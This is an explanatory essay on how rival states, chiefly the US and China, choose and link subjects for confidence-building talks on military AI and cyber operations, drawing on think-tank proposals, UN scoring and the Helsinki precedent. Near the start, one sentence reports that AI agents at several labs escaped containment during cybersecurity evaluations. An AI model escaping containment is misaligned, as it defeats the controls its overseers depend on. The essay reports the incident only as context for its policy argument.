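# How rival states set the agenda for confidence-building talks on AI and cyber issues

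## What confidence-building measures are and what an agenda does

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps that states take to reduce fear and misreading of each other without cutting their armed forces. Rival governments have agreed on such steps for troops, missiles and warships since the Cold War, and are now trying to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI) and for cyber operations, in which one state uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage another. Before rivals can agree on a measure, they have to agree on an agenda, which is the list of subjects they have accepted for discussion, with the limits on each.

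Suppose one country's armed forces run an AI system that searches foreign networks for weaknesses. The system malfunctions, picks the wrong target and shuts down part of a rival's power grid. Officials in the rival capital see the damage and trace it, with some doubt, to its source, but they cannot see that the system malfunctioned. If they assume the damage was deliberate and strike back, the first country will believe it is the victim of an attack, because it never ordered one itself. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler raise much the same case in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Part of this scenario has already happened in testing. Ben Hayum, also of CNAS, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that their AI agents had escaped containment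 during cybersecurity evaluations.

Melanie Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a crisis of this sort into initiation, action, effect and response. The cause, which lies in the initiation phase, may be a software error that engineers can identify, an error that they cannot, a signal distorted by natural conditions, or a government's own decision. The other state sees only the action and its effect, which can look the same whatever the cause, so it has to guess the cause when choosing a response. Cyber operations make that guess less reliable. The European think tank interface points to the difficulty of attributing incidents and to false-flag operations, in which an attacker poses as somebody else.

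Military software contributed to a fatal mistake long before current AI. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the ship's Aegis air-defence system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew kept to the first reading. The paper adds that the commander of a second American ship nearby had judged the aircraft to be civilian, but trusted Aegis over his own judgement and did not share his assessment.

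CBMs reduce how much states have to guess about each other's actions. In the power-grid case, a direct line would let the damaged state ask what happened before it retaliates. It could believe the answer more easily if the other side had already promised to report malfunctions and if it knew something about how the other side tests its systems. These measures would not repair the grid or require the AI system's owner to give it up.

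### How the measures differ from arms limits

A confidence-building measure (CBM) usually changes what a rival knows about a state's arsenal, or how forces behave when they meet. It usually leaves the arsenal itself alone, whereas an arms limit caps or cuts what a state may own, such as its number of missiles. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (Puscas, 2024), dates the term's entry into diplomatic language to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, under which 35 states agreed to voluntary measures on major military activities. The United States and the Soviet Union had already used such measures, setting up their leaders' hotline in 1963 and signing the Incidents at Sea agreement on the conduct of their navies in 1972.

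Most CBMs are voluntary. Shoker and colleagues see this as an advantage in a new field because governments that would not stake their credibility on a treaty may still join, and they can revise or drop a measure as the technology changes. Voluntary measures are weakly enforced, but breaking them still has consequences. Experts whom Puscas consulted observed that states met stern political reactions when they abruptly abandoned long-standing practices, such as reporting their own nuclear activities.

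CBMs help when neither side wants to fight and each misjudges the other. They do little against a state that means to attack, and some strategists think they can make matters worse. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, China's military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. One explanation that Shoker and colleagues report is that Chinese officers thought such measures made brazen behaviour normal, because a rival protected by them can take more risks. Another is that nobody in the Chinese system wanted to pass the message to their superiors.

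### The main kinds

The UN's disarmament office keeps a public repository of military measures in UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*. Five kinds matter most for what follows.

- **Exchange of information.** States give each other standing facts about their forces, for instance where their units are based.
- **Notification.** A state announces a particular event in advance, such as a missile test, so that the neighbour's radar crews do not take it for an attack.
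- **Communication links.** The 1963 hotline gave the two leaders a direct connection, which they used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.
- **Observation.** A state invites foreign officers to watch an exercise, and they can check with their own eyes what the notification told them.
- **Restraint.** A state agrees to avoid certain acts, such as holding exercises on a neighbour's election day.

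Restraint measures overlap with arms control. The same repository includes limits on the number of weapons in use and on troops near a sensitive region. Puscas finds that states have promoted restraint less often than the other kinds of measures in multilateral talks, and have mostly promoted it in bilateral or regional ones. UNODA holds that confidence can make it easier to agree on arms limits later, which gives some governments a reason to want confidence-building talks and others a reason to be wary of them.

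### What an agenda settles before talks begin

The agenda fixes the talks in several respects, and each is open to bargaining.

An agenda's breadth is the number of subjects it covers. When US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in September 2026, the discussion did not include American export controls on AI chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). This decision about breadth meant that the two governments could discuss accidents without settling their disagreement about chips.

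Scope is the range of systems, places, actors and events that a single subject covers. Loose wording about scope can hide a large disagreement. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent described an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes a sentence in which he applied it to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The first phrase covers software that chooses a patrol route, but the second does not. Negotiators who wanted a rule that officers could follow would have to choose between the two.

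The order of an agenda matters because a proposal that fails on its own may succeed as part of something states have already agreed on. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, describes this in the UN's cyber talks of 2021 to 2025. Early proposals for communication tests and exercises won little support. They did better once states had agreed on a directory of points of contact, the named offices that answer messages from abroad, because the tests were then a way to make the directory work.

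The choice of participants determines who can answer questions during the talks. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a think tank's proposal, would place industry representatives and technical officials in subgroups under a coordinating group and introduce the work in phases. Disclosure rules determine how much those people may reveal. In a response to Sisson, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, suggests that the United States and China share their principles for testing military AI and their ways of documenting it, but not the code.

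Before talks begin, governments often negotiate a mandate, an agreed text that defines what the talks may and may not cover. A tight mandate protects each side from surprise demands, but it can also exclude important topics. Shoker and colleagues point to the UN talks on conventional weapons, which deal with what the forum has identified as weapons. AI that generates text or images is not obviously a weapon, so it mostly falls outside those talks, although a forged video of a president ordering surrender could affect a war.

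After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. Readouts are partisan, and the differences between them are often informative. In China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions, which Bessent stressed in a television interview the next day. The two governments' accounts had also differed in May 2026, when, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, a White House fact sheet listed agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm. A commitment that appears in only one side's account is a weak basis for a measure that both sides must carry out.

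Diplomats also sort talks by who attends. Track 1 talks are between officials acting for their governments. Track 2 talks are between private experts, who can speak more freely and without committing their governments. Track 1.5 talks mix officials and private experts. In May 2024 American and Chinese envoys held their governments' first official AI dialogue, a Track 1 meeting, in Geneva, while experts from the two countries met unofficially for Track 2 talks in Thailand, as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported.

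### Why AI and cyber are harder subjects than troops or ships

Foreign observers can count tanks at an exercise or photograph a warship in port by satellite, but they can't observe software in a comparable way. Kahl, in the response to Sisson, observes that a drone or satellite with AI software is extremely hard to tell from one without it. Even a system's owner may not know what it can do. Shoker and colleagues note that developers often discover a model's abilities only by testing it after training, so a government could honestly give an assurance that later proves false.

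A second problem, Kahl adds, is that the same software, such as a hacking tool, is likely to be in both civilian and military networks. An inspector checking whether a military was keeping its word might need access to systems that also serve banks or telephone companies. The more access a state gave, the more a rival could learn about its weaknesses. This problem also arises in talks about warships, but a navy can show a ship's deck without handing over the plans of its engine. It is harder to show part of a software system without revealing sensitive details.

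Companies also hold much of the knowledge, since they build most of the leading AI models, and diplomats cannot offer reassurance about systems they do not understand or know about. Participants in the 2023 workshop behind Shoker and colleagues' proceedings singled out this gap between technologists and policymakers as a threat to the whole idea of confidence-building measures for AI. A defence ministry can order its navy to report a collision, but to learn of an accident inside a company's laboratory, it needs the company's cooperation or a law that compels disclosure.

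Rival states may also define terms differently. American and Chinese experts in a Track 2 dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 found they needed parallel glossaries, one from each side, to understand each other's AI terms. Phrases that sound settled are among the least certain in meaning. Two governments could both promise "human control" but build very different systems. Sun Chenghao, another respondent to Sisson, warns that in many systems officially under human control, the human merely gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

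Some states want to keep the ambiguity. Shoker and colleagues point out that governments sometimes choose cyber tools because victims struggle to trace them, and exploit doubt about what counts as escalation. A clear definition or a duty to report would take away these governments' advantage. Their interest in ambiguity is perhaps the hardest difficulty, since better technology for checking compliance would not remove it.

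### An early list for AI

The 2023 workshop was an early attempt to apply the Cold War idea of confidence-building measures to AI. OpenAI and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted it, and participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They looked at foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and left out cyber risks because they thought the subject deserved its own forum. They listed seven measures, and the proceedings openly discuss the weaknesses.

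| Measure | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Let rivals ask who or what caused an event | A state may refuse the call |
| Incident sharing | Spread knowledge of failures and near misses | No agreement on what counts as an incident |
| Model and system cards | Publish a model's uses, limits and test results | Outsiders struggle to verify them, and rivals have reasons to misreport |
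| Content provenance and watermarks | Show that AI made an image, recording or text | Users can strip out or forge the marks |
| Collaborative red teaming | Have several parties probe a model for dangerous abilities | Hard to organise where trust is low |
| Table-top exercises | Rehearse a crisis on paper | Hard to organise where trust is low |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Give developers common tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests | Export laws restrict some weapons-related information |

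Several of these measures require more from companies than from governments because companies have the relevant knowledge. The measures also differ in how much they reveal about a model. A hotline reveals almost nothing, while joint red teaming lets the other party test the model itself.

The United States and China have since taken up three of the ideas at least in part. In September 2026 they announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share testing methods.

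Those steps belong to a formal AI dialogue that the two governments opened in 2026, after Trump and Xi agreed to it in May. It is the first under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Both countries' armed forces are building AI into their weapons and command systems, so an accident like the one with the power grid could happen between them. The agenda they set will affect whether their officials have an agreed way to explain such an accident.

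## How negotiators choose which subjects to discuss

After an accident like the one with the power grid, two rival governments could discuss hacking tools, the testing of military software, hotlines or safety inside AI companies. They can't usefully discuss all of these at once. Analysts who debate which to choose rarely set out formal criteria, but most of their arguments rely on one of four tests.

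### Four tests for a subject

One test of a subject is whether both governments want to avoid the same outcome. CNAS (2021) based an early case for confidence-building measures for AI on all countries' interest in preventing inadvertent war, meaning a war nobody intended to start.

Negotiators also need subjects on which each government can act without losing an advantage it values. Those advantages include secrets, and some subjects expose far more of them than others. Kahl recommends "no-regrets" measures, which a state would be glad to have taken even if relations got worse.

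Each government also needs a way to see whether the other is keeping its word. This is hard with AI, because outsiders can rarely tell which software is military or which weapons use AI.

Finally, a subject should allow for a partial agreement that would be useful even if the talks went no further. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposes that China and the United States begin by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Those contacts would be useful immediately, and the two governments could later build them into a fuller crisis system.

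One of Kahl's proposals shows how the tests work together. He suggests that the United States and China notify each other of peacetime exercises involving AI-enabled forces, such as drone swarms. Each military has reason to fear that the other will mistake an exercise for an attack. Announcing when and where an exercise will happen would reveal little about the software. Radar and satellites would often detect an unannounced swarm, although they might not show whether AI was flying it. Even notices covering only one stretch of sea would prevent some misreadings there. A ban on AI in drones would do much worse on these tests, since both militaries would give up a great deal and neither could check that the other was complying.

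### Ranking the dangers

These tests help show whether talks on a subject could succeed, but not how dangerous the subject is. Sisson sets out three ways to rank dangers.

The usual method multiplies the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects. Suppose officials rate the harm from a misdirected cyberattack at 10 and the harm from a failure in nuclear early warning at 1,000. If they put the yearly chances at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, both dangers score 0.1. The nuclear failure becomes the clear priority if its true chance is ten times higher, and the cyberattack does if that chance is ten times lower. Sisson acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to estimate such probabilities for military AI. Sun Chenghao, who also works at the Tsinghua centre, adds that there are too few data on real failures.

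Officials could instead count the scenarios in which each type of system might start a crisis, though they would miss any they failed to foresee. Or they could start with the systems closest to military use. Sun finds this last method the most practical, but he would also monitor new technologies because he warns that an immature one may suddenly enter service. Sisson sees no basis for expecting any one method to prevent more crises than the others. In a reply to Sisson, Xiao thinks jointly ranking the systems would itself be a good first subject, because the work is technical and could correct misperceptions on both sides.

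### What 44 documents had in common

One way to look for shared fears is to compare what each country has written for its own people and companies. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, reading 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages. These included regulations, technical standards, draft laws, company white papers and reports on new models. The researchers left out international declarations, which governments write for foreign audiences.

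The researchers went through each document line by line and tagged relevant passages by the risk or AI governance method they concerned, which produced 430 quotations. They adapted their categories from AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI policy documents. Two of the researchers then separately graded the overlap between the two countries in each category and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding in both countries. "Moderate" meant some overlap with key differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

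| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; systems whose workings people cannot explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
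| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

Most of the strong grades went to subjects that have little to do with war. For example, both countries want companies to tell users how an AI system reaches its decisions, but that is unlikely to matter in a crisis between them. The subjects closest to national security earned moderate grades. Input controls, which limit data and computing power and are therefore the subject closest to chip export controls, earned a weak grade.

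China and the United States can differ greatly even on a subject with a moderate grade. Documents from both countries mention the danger that AI will help people make chemical weapons. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research body, placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much a model adds to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A Chinese evaluator might therefore check whether a model produces forbidden text, while an American one might check whether it makes a weapon easier to build.

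Siddiqui and colleagues would have the two governments discuss how to test models for dangers to national security and how to keep advanced AI from non-state groups, although neither subject earned a strong grade. They would send reliability and adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, to technical standards bodies, and model registration to Track 2 talks. They acknowledge that the subjects with the most common ground are not necessarily the ones where dialogue would do the most good.

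The evidence has aged, since the researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and much of the American material came from Biden's order, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. The types of sources also differ between the two countries. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, while company documents supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese ones, so the grades partly compare Chinese companies with a single American administration. The researchers also chose not to calculate a formal reliability score, which would show how often people who code the same passages separately agree, so it is hard to know how many grades would change with different coders. The table is useful as a list of leads, but it is weak evidence about what either government would accept now.

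### Whether shared wording shows shared interest

Siddiqui and colleagues found that American and Chinese documents both call for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from theft. But each government may well think of the other as the likely thief. Xiao describes a 2026 debate in Washington over whether Chinese firms had "distilled" leading American models, after which Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Distilling a model means training another system to copy its abilities. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this conflict by narrowing the subject to theft by non-state hackers, whom both governments have reason to fear.

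Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, found that experts in both countries have used similar language to warn about AI systems that escape human control. But the Chinese standard that warns about self-replicating models also treats content that violates "core Socialist values" as a main security risk. If the agenda listed only "AI security", Chinese officials could fairly raise political speech, and American officials would probably refuse to discuss it. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that the concern exists in both countries but not how common it is.

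A government's interests can also change while the wording of a proposal stays much the same. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A new administration had taken office by then, and its delegates objected that the text risked leading towards a global governance regime.

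States can agree without sharing a vocabulary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* records that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams needed parallel glossaries, yet agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Delegates at a UN workshop that Puscas describes pointed out that states had developed confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. A government's willingness to accept a measure that binds its own forces is probably better evidence of its interests than the vocabulary it uses.

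### What American and Chinese experts propose

Webster and Hass wrote *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* for Brookings after Biden and Xi announced official AI talks in November 2023. They warned that "AI" could mean anything from self-driving cars to face-swapping apps, and proposed three groups of subjects.

The first group of subjects covered military uses of AI, where the aim was to set shared expectations for testing systems before armed forces field them. An understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons also seemed a possible early success. The second group covered data sharing. Combined data could help research on climate or disease, but each government worries about what a rival could learn from satellite readings or human genomes, so experts would first have to develop methods that both governments trust. The third group covered common standards, such as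 compatible labels for AI-generated content, which are of little use if each country adopts its own.

Webster and Hass would have each side set aside a grievance that matters to it. The talks would leave out chip export controls, because the Biden administration would not bargain over them, and China's use of AI for domestic surveillance, because condemning it would produce no progress.

Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have looked for what they call areas of mutual vulnerability. They suggested in 2024 that officials discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, the use of AI to help release dangerous pathogens, and deepfakes (forged recordings or images of real people). Kahl's later list focuses more on military crises. It includes a shared catalogue of the ways AI systems fail, agreed procedures for proving that a message on an official channel is genuine,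 and a rule that a human must authorise any use of weapons when the two militaries meet in peacetime. He would also expand the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons to include a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems.

American and Chinese authors disagree most clearly about which subjects are easy. In the May 2026 CNAS commentary, Stokes and Remler call military AI "the most tractable issue" because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. They expect talks on the misuse of AI to be harder because of distrust over COVID-19 and China's pursuit of dissidents. They also expect more difficulty with AI's effects on society, where the two countries' ideas differ as much as their political systems.

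Xiao's order is nearly the reverse. Writing in September 2026, she puts misuse by non-state groups first, as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Her suggestions include a list of protected infrastructure and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. She puts malfunctions of advanced systems second, and suggests joint work on testing and incident reports. She thinks effects on children, jobs and education may be the easiest subjects because they are the least politically sensitive.

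Stokes and Remler rank subjects mainly by shared fear, and both governments have most reason to fear accidents between their armed forces. Xiao gives more weight to how little a subject requires of each side, and discussing schools or fraud requires nothing of either military. Her easier subjects may do little to prevent a war, but the military subjects that Stokes and Remler favor touch the secrets that governments guard most closely.

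Two other Chinese scholars set conditions on what China should accept, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (Concordia AI newsletter, May 2026). Sun wants to extend the nuclear understanding to other nuclear powers and set detailed "red lines" for AI in nuclear command, because he considers a total ban unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would limit the talks to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control. She insists on reciprocity and rejects any arrangement that would subject China to risk reviews designed by the United States alone. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI and open-source models.

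None of these lists is government policy. Xiao observes that Beijing had not published its own agenda, which left Americans to propose many of the subjects. The lists are also not fully independent. Kahl, Sun and Xiao all take part in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, so some of their agreement may reflect years of talking to one another.

### What other governments would accept

Puscas reports scores from a wider group, which the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gathered in May 2024. Delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored ten suggested measures for AI, giving each measure, or each way of carrying it out, one mark from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and another for likely impact.

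A public commitment to write a national AI strategy had the highest acceptability score, 3.7, and scored 3.3 for impact. Agreed principles for particular high-risk uses of AI, possibly including promises to refrain from some of them, had the highest impact score, 3.6, and scored 3.2 for acceptability. Regular talks between militaries about scenarios that might escalate scored 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact. A new UN expert group on confidence-building measures came last, at 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact.

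The pattern fits the idea that states prefer measures that commit them to little. But the scores differ by only a few tenths of a point, and Puscas cautions that a larger group might have answered differently. Delegates were also scoring the measures in general, and might have given lower scores with a particular rival in mind.

More recent UN discussions have covered a broad range of military subjects. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a three-day meeting in Geneva in June, the first of its kind under UN auspices. Participants discussed software that picks targets, software that recommends actions to commanders, and AI in nuclear command. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend.

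On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a new resolution with 171 states in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The rivals seem to find research easier to support than negotiation. All five major nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have given money to UNIDIR's new centre on AI and security, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre is also starting work on misuse of AI by armed groups, a subject on both Xiao's list and Bessent's. In May Bessent said the aim of the coming talks with China was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

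### Four subjects compared

The scores below are judgements based on these arguments. "High" means that a subject does well on the test, so a high score for cost means that a government would give up little by acting. A single score means that American and Chinese officials would probably give similar answers.

| Subject | Shared fear | Cost | Visibility | Partial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | High | High | Low | High |
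| AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure | High | Medium | Low | US medium, China high |
| Misuse by non-state groups | US medium, China high | US high, China medium | Medium | High |
| Chip export controls | Low | US low, China high | High | US low, China high |

Xiao sees voluntary lists as a good start on infrastructure. American sceptics would value them less because they doubt that China kept to a 2015 cybersecurity agreement.

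American and Chinese officials seem to share a concern about misuse of AI by non-state groups, but they are likely to disagree over how to define it. American officials may suspect that China would count dissidents among the dangerous groups. Chinese officials may suspect that measures to keep powerful models from terrorists would end up restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and several leading Chinese companies publish. Cai's warning about open-source models suggests such a worry.

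The two governments disagree most sharply about export controls. American officials see them as protecting national security, while Xiao writes that from China's perspective they are meant to contain its AI development. If the controls were relaxed, the United States would lose an advantage and China would gain. Yet of the four subjects, export controls are the easiest to observe, because governments publish their export rules. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear launch, even though it is almost impossible for an outsider to check. In these two cases, at least, shared fear and the size of the concessions mattered more than the ability to verify.

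Chips can affect the talks even when they are not on the agenda. Xiao does not list export controls among her subjects, but she suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting.

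## Linking subjects together or keeping them apart

On their own, chip export controls would be a poor subject for confidence-building talks, but a government might still want them on the agenda as something to trade. Diplomats call this issue linkage, which means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. Linkage can produce agreements that rivals would never reach one subject at a time, but it can also let a quarrel over one subject stop progress on all the others.

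### How two bad deals can make a good one

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett noted in the journal International Organization (1979) that most well-known proposals for linkage came from governments that wanted to use their strength on one subject to get their way on another. They argued that linkage could also benefit both sides, as trade does, because each state gives up something it values less for something it values more.

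Suppose states A and B are discussing two subjects. Subject X is advance notice of exercises with AI-enabled drones. B holds most of these exercises, so A would learn a lot and B would lose some secrecy. Subject Y is reports of accidents at AI companies. Most of the companies are in A, so A would bear the burden and B would learn more. The table gives each subject an invented value, where zero means no agreement.

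| Subject | Value to A | Value to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: notice of drone exercises | +5 | −2 | B refuses |
| Y: reports of AI accidents | −3 | +6 | A refuses |
| X and Y together | +2 | +4 | Both accept |

Two rival states, A and B, may each object to a different subject, X or Y. Each subject would do more good than harm overall, but all the harm from X would fall on B and all the harm from Y would fall on A. A could in principle pay B to accept X, but rival governments seldom pay each other cash for military concessions, so A accepts Y in exchange.

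Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding a subject can create, widen or destroy a "zone of possible agreement", the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. For example, a deal on two subjects might be worth +2 to state A. If state B insisted on a third subject worth +1 to B and −3 to A, A's total would fall to −1 and A would walk away. Dropping the third subject would then make agreement possible again.

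Sebenius also found that a powerful state can add subjects to a negotiation to obtain one-sided gains. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) gives the example of President Nixon, who got Japan to restrict its textile exports by linking the restrictions to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Nixon could have put similar pressure on Taiwan, but he resisted every attempt to link trade with security there. Musgrave concludes that a president's ability to refuse linkage may matter more than the ability to force it.

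Some statistical evidence suggests that linkage helps. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) compared successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers of trade cooperation substantially raised the chance of agreement. Including the failures was important because signed treaties alone cannot show how often linkage was tried without success. But these governments were negotiating to become allies, and rivals may be slower to believe that the other side will keep its part of a linked deal.

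The order of delivery matters for the same reason. If B began sending notices in January and A's first accident report was not due until December, A could receive eleven months of notices and then back out. Rivals would probably want to start both measures on the same day or introduce them in small matching steps.

### What linkage costs

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argue that states limit how many subjects they link partly because each extra one takes time to negotiate and gives somebody another chance to hold up the whole agreement to win more concessions. They also warn of "unraveling", in which failure on one subject spreads to every subject linked to it.

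Critics of linkage also expect parties to withhold information when they bargain over many subjects at once, according to Jepsen's study of climate negotiations, *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed*. This would be particularly awkward in confidence-building talks. A government that plans to trade its consent to a hotline for a concession on another subject has a reason to pretend that it does not want the hotline, and its rival may mistake the pretence for hostility.

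The risk that a linked package will unravel grows quickly with the number of subjects. Suppose each subject independently has a 10% chance of breaking down in any year, and any breakdown stops the whole package. A package of two subjects survives the year with probability 0.90², or 0.81, and a package of eight survives with probability 0.90⁸, or about 0.43. If negotiators kept the eight subjects apart, an average of 7.2 would survive the year. If they linked them, the average would be only 3.4, because one breakdown would stop all eight.

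This calculation treats the breakdowns as independent. If the most likely cause is a military crisis that would stop all eight subjects anyway, packaging them adds much less risk. Linkage may also make each breakdown less likely, since a state that walks out over one subject loses the other seven. But for the package to survive as often as a single unlinked subject, linkage would have to cut the yearly chance of a breakdown on each subject from 10% to about 1.3%.

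Linkage is still worth the risk when the alternative is no agreement. In the example with A and B, the package of X and Y has a 0.81 chance of surviving the year. If a breakdown leaves both sides with nothing, A can expect 0.81 × 2, or about 1.6, and B can expect about 3.2. Without linkage, each would get zero.

The two sides could also discuss a hotline that is worth +1 to each and that both would accept by itself. If they keep it separate, A's expected total rises to about 2.5 and B's to about 4.1. If they add it to the package, the package's chance of survival drops to 0.73, and the expected totals are only about 2.2 for A and 3.6 for B. Both sides therefore do better by keeping the hotline separate, unless one of them needs the extra gain to accept the other subjects.

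### When theory predicts a broad agenda

Koremenos and her colleagues offer three predictions about when states will cover more subjects. They use "scope" to mean the number of subjects, or breadth. They call the predictions conjectures because they reasoned from assumptions about self-interested states and did not formally prove them.

They expect states to link more subjects when many states with different interests take part, since those differences create chances to exchange concessions. They expect the same when a subject mainly benefits some states and burdens others. They also expect it when a state would be tempted to cheat on one subject, because the threat of losing cooperation on another may deter it. For example, the United States might resist pressure to tax European wine because it expects Europe to retaliate against American beef. In all three situations, they expect states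 to keep adding subjects until the burden of adding another would roughly equal the benefit.

AI talks between two rivals have only two parties, but they still involve unequal burdens and a temptation to cheat. The theory therefore supports linking some subjects, but not all of them.

How well linkage enforces an agreement also depends on how the subjects relate to each other. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, a paper held in Cambridge's repository, finds that linkage helps when subjects are separate or can substitute for each other, and hurts when each makes the other more valuable. Two crisis hotlines are substitutes. Losing one matters little while the other works, but losing both matters a great deal, so a threat to cut both is strong. A hotline and a system of exercise notices are closer to complements, because officials can use the hotline to ask about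 a notice. Once a state has lost one, losing the other hurts less, so a threat to cut both adds less than it seems to. Many confidence-building measures complement each other, which weakens the case for using one to enforce another.

### Helsinki: three baskets and one signature

The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which produced the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, is the best-known case of successful linkage in confidence-building. The Soviet Union wanted a conference that would accept Europe's post-war borders. Before agreeing to it, Western governments insisted on talks to reduce conventional forces and on substantial progress over Germany and Berlin, according to SHR Monitor's *SHR Historical Context* (2026). Some later pressed for freer movement of people, information and ideas. By late 1972 there was enough progress for the governments to plan preparatory meetings.

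*Preparing for Helsinki* (2020), by historians at the British Foreign Office, describes how the 35 states sorted their subjects into three "baskets". The first, on security, included principles for relations between states, such as respect for human rights, and military measures, such as notice of large manoeuvres. The second covered economics, science, technology and the environment. The third covered humanitarian matters such as human contacts and the movement of people.

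Experts negotiated in Geneva from September 1973 to July 1975. According to CVCE, a European history archive, they worked in three main committees, one for each basket of issues, with subcommittees and working groups below them. The results went into a single Final Act for the heads of state and government to adopt. A government could negotiate the details of trade or military notices separately, but it could not sign one basket without the others.

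Recent laboratory work suggests why Geneva's committee structure may have helped. *Structuring success* (2026) reports two experiments on negotiations with many issues. Negotiators who grouped the issues into packages reached better joint results than those who took up every issue at once. In the second experiment, this worked only if the packages stayed open until the final agreement, because closing one early removed chances to trade across packages. Geneva's committees followed much the same plan, though the diplomats had far more at stake than people in an experiment.

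Linking subjects together made the negotiations slow. The Helsinki Final Act took nearly three years to negotiate, according to Davy in *Introduction*, who also credits it with encouraging dissent in the Soviet bloc and contributing to the peaceful end of the Cold War. Soviet leaders probably did not expect these effects when they accepted the human rights language. A state that accepts a package can find that part of it harms its interests much more than it expected.

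Helsinki fits the prediction that many states with different interests will choose a broad agenda, but it is weaker evidence that breadth alone produced the agreement. Governments had made progress on Germany and Berlin before the conference opened, so the agenda did not have to cover one of the hardest disputes. The link between subjects was also much looser after the states signed. The Final Act was a political commitment, not a treaty, and a later quarrel over human contacts did not automatically cancel the military notices.

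### Reykjavik: the package that came apart

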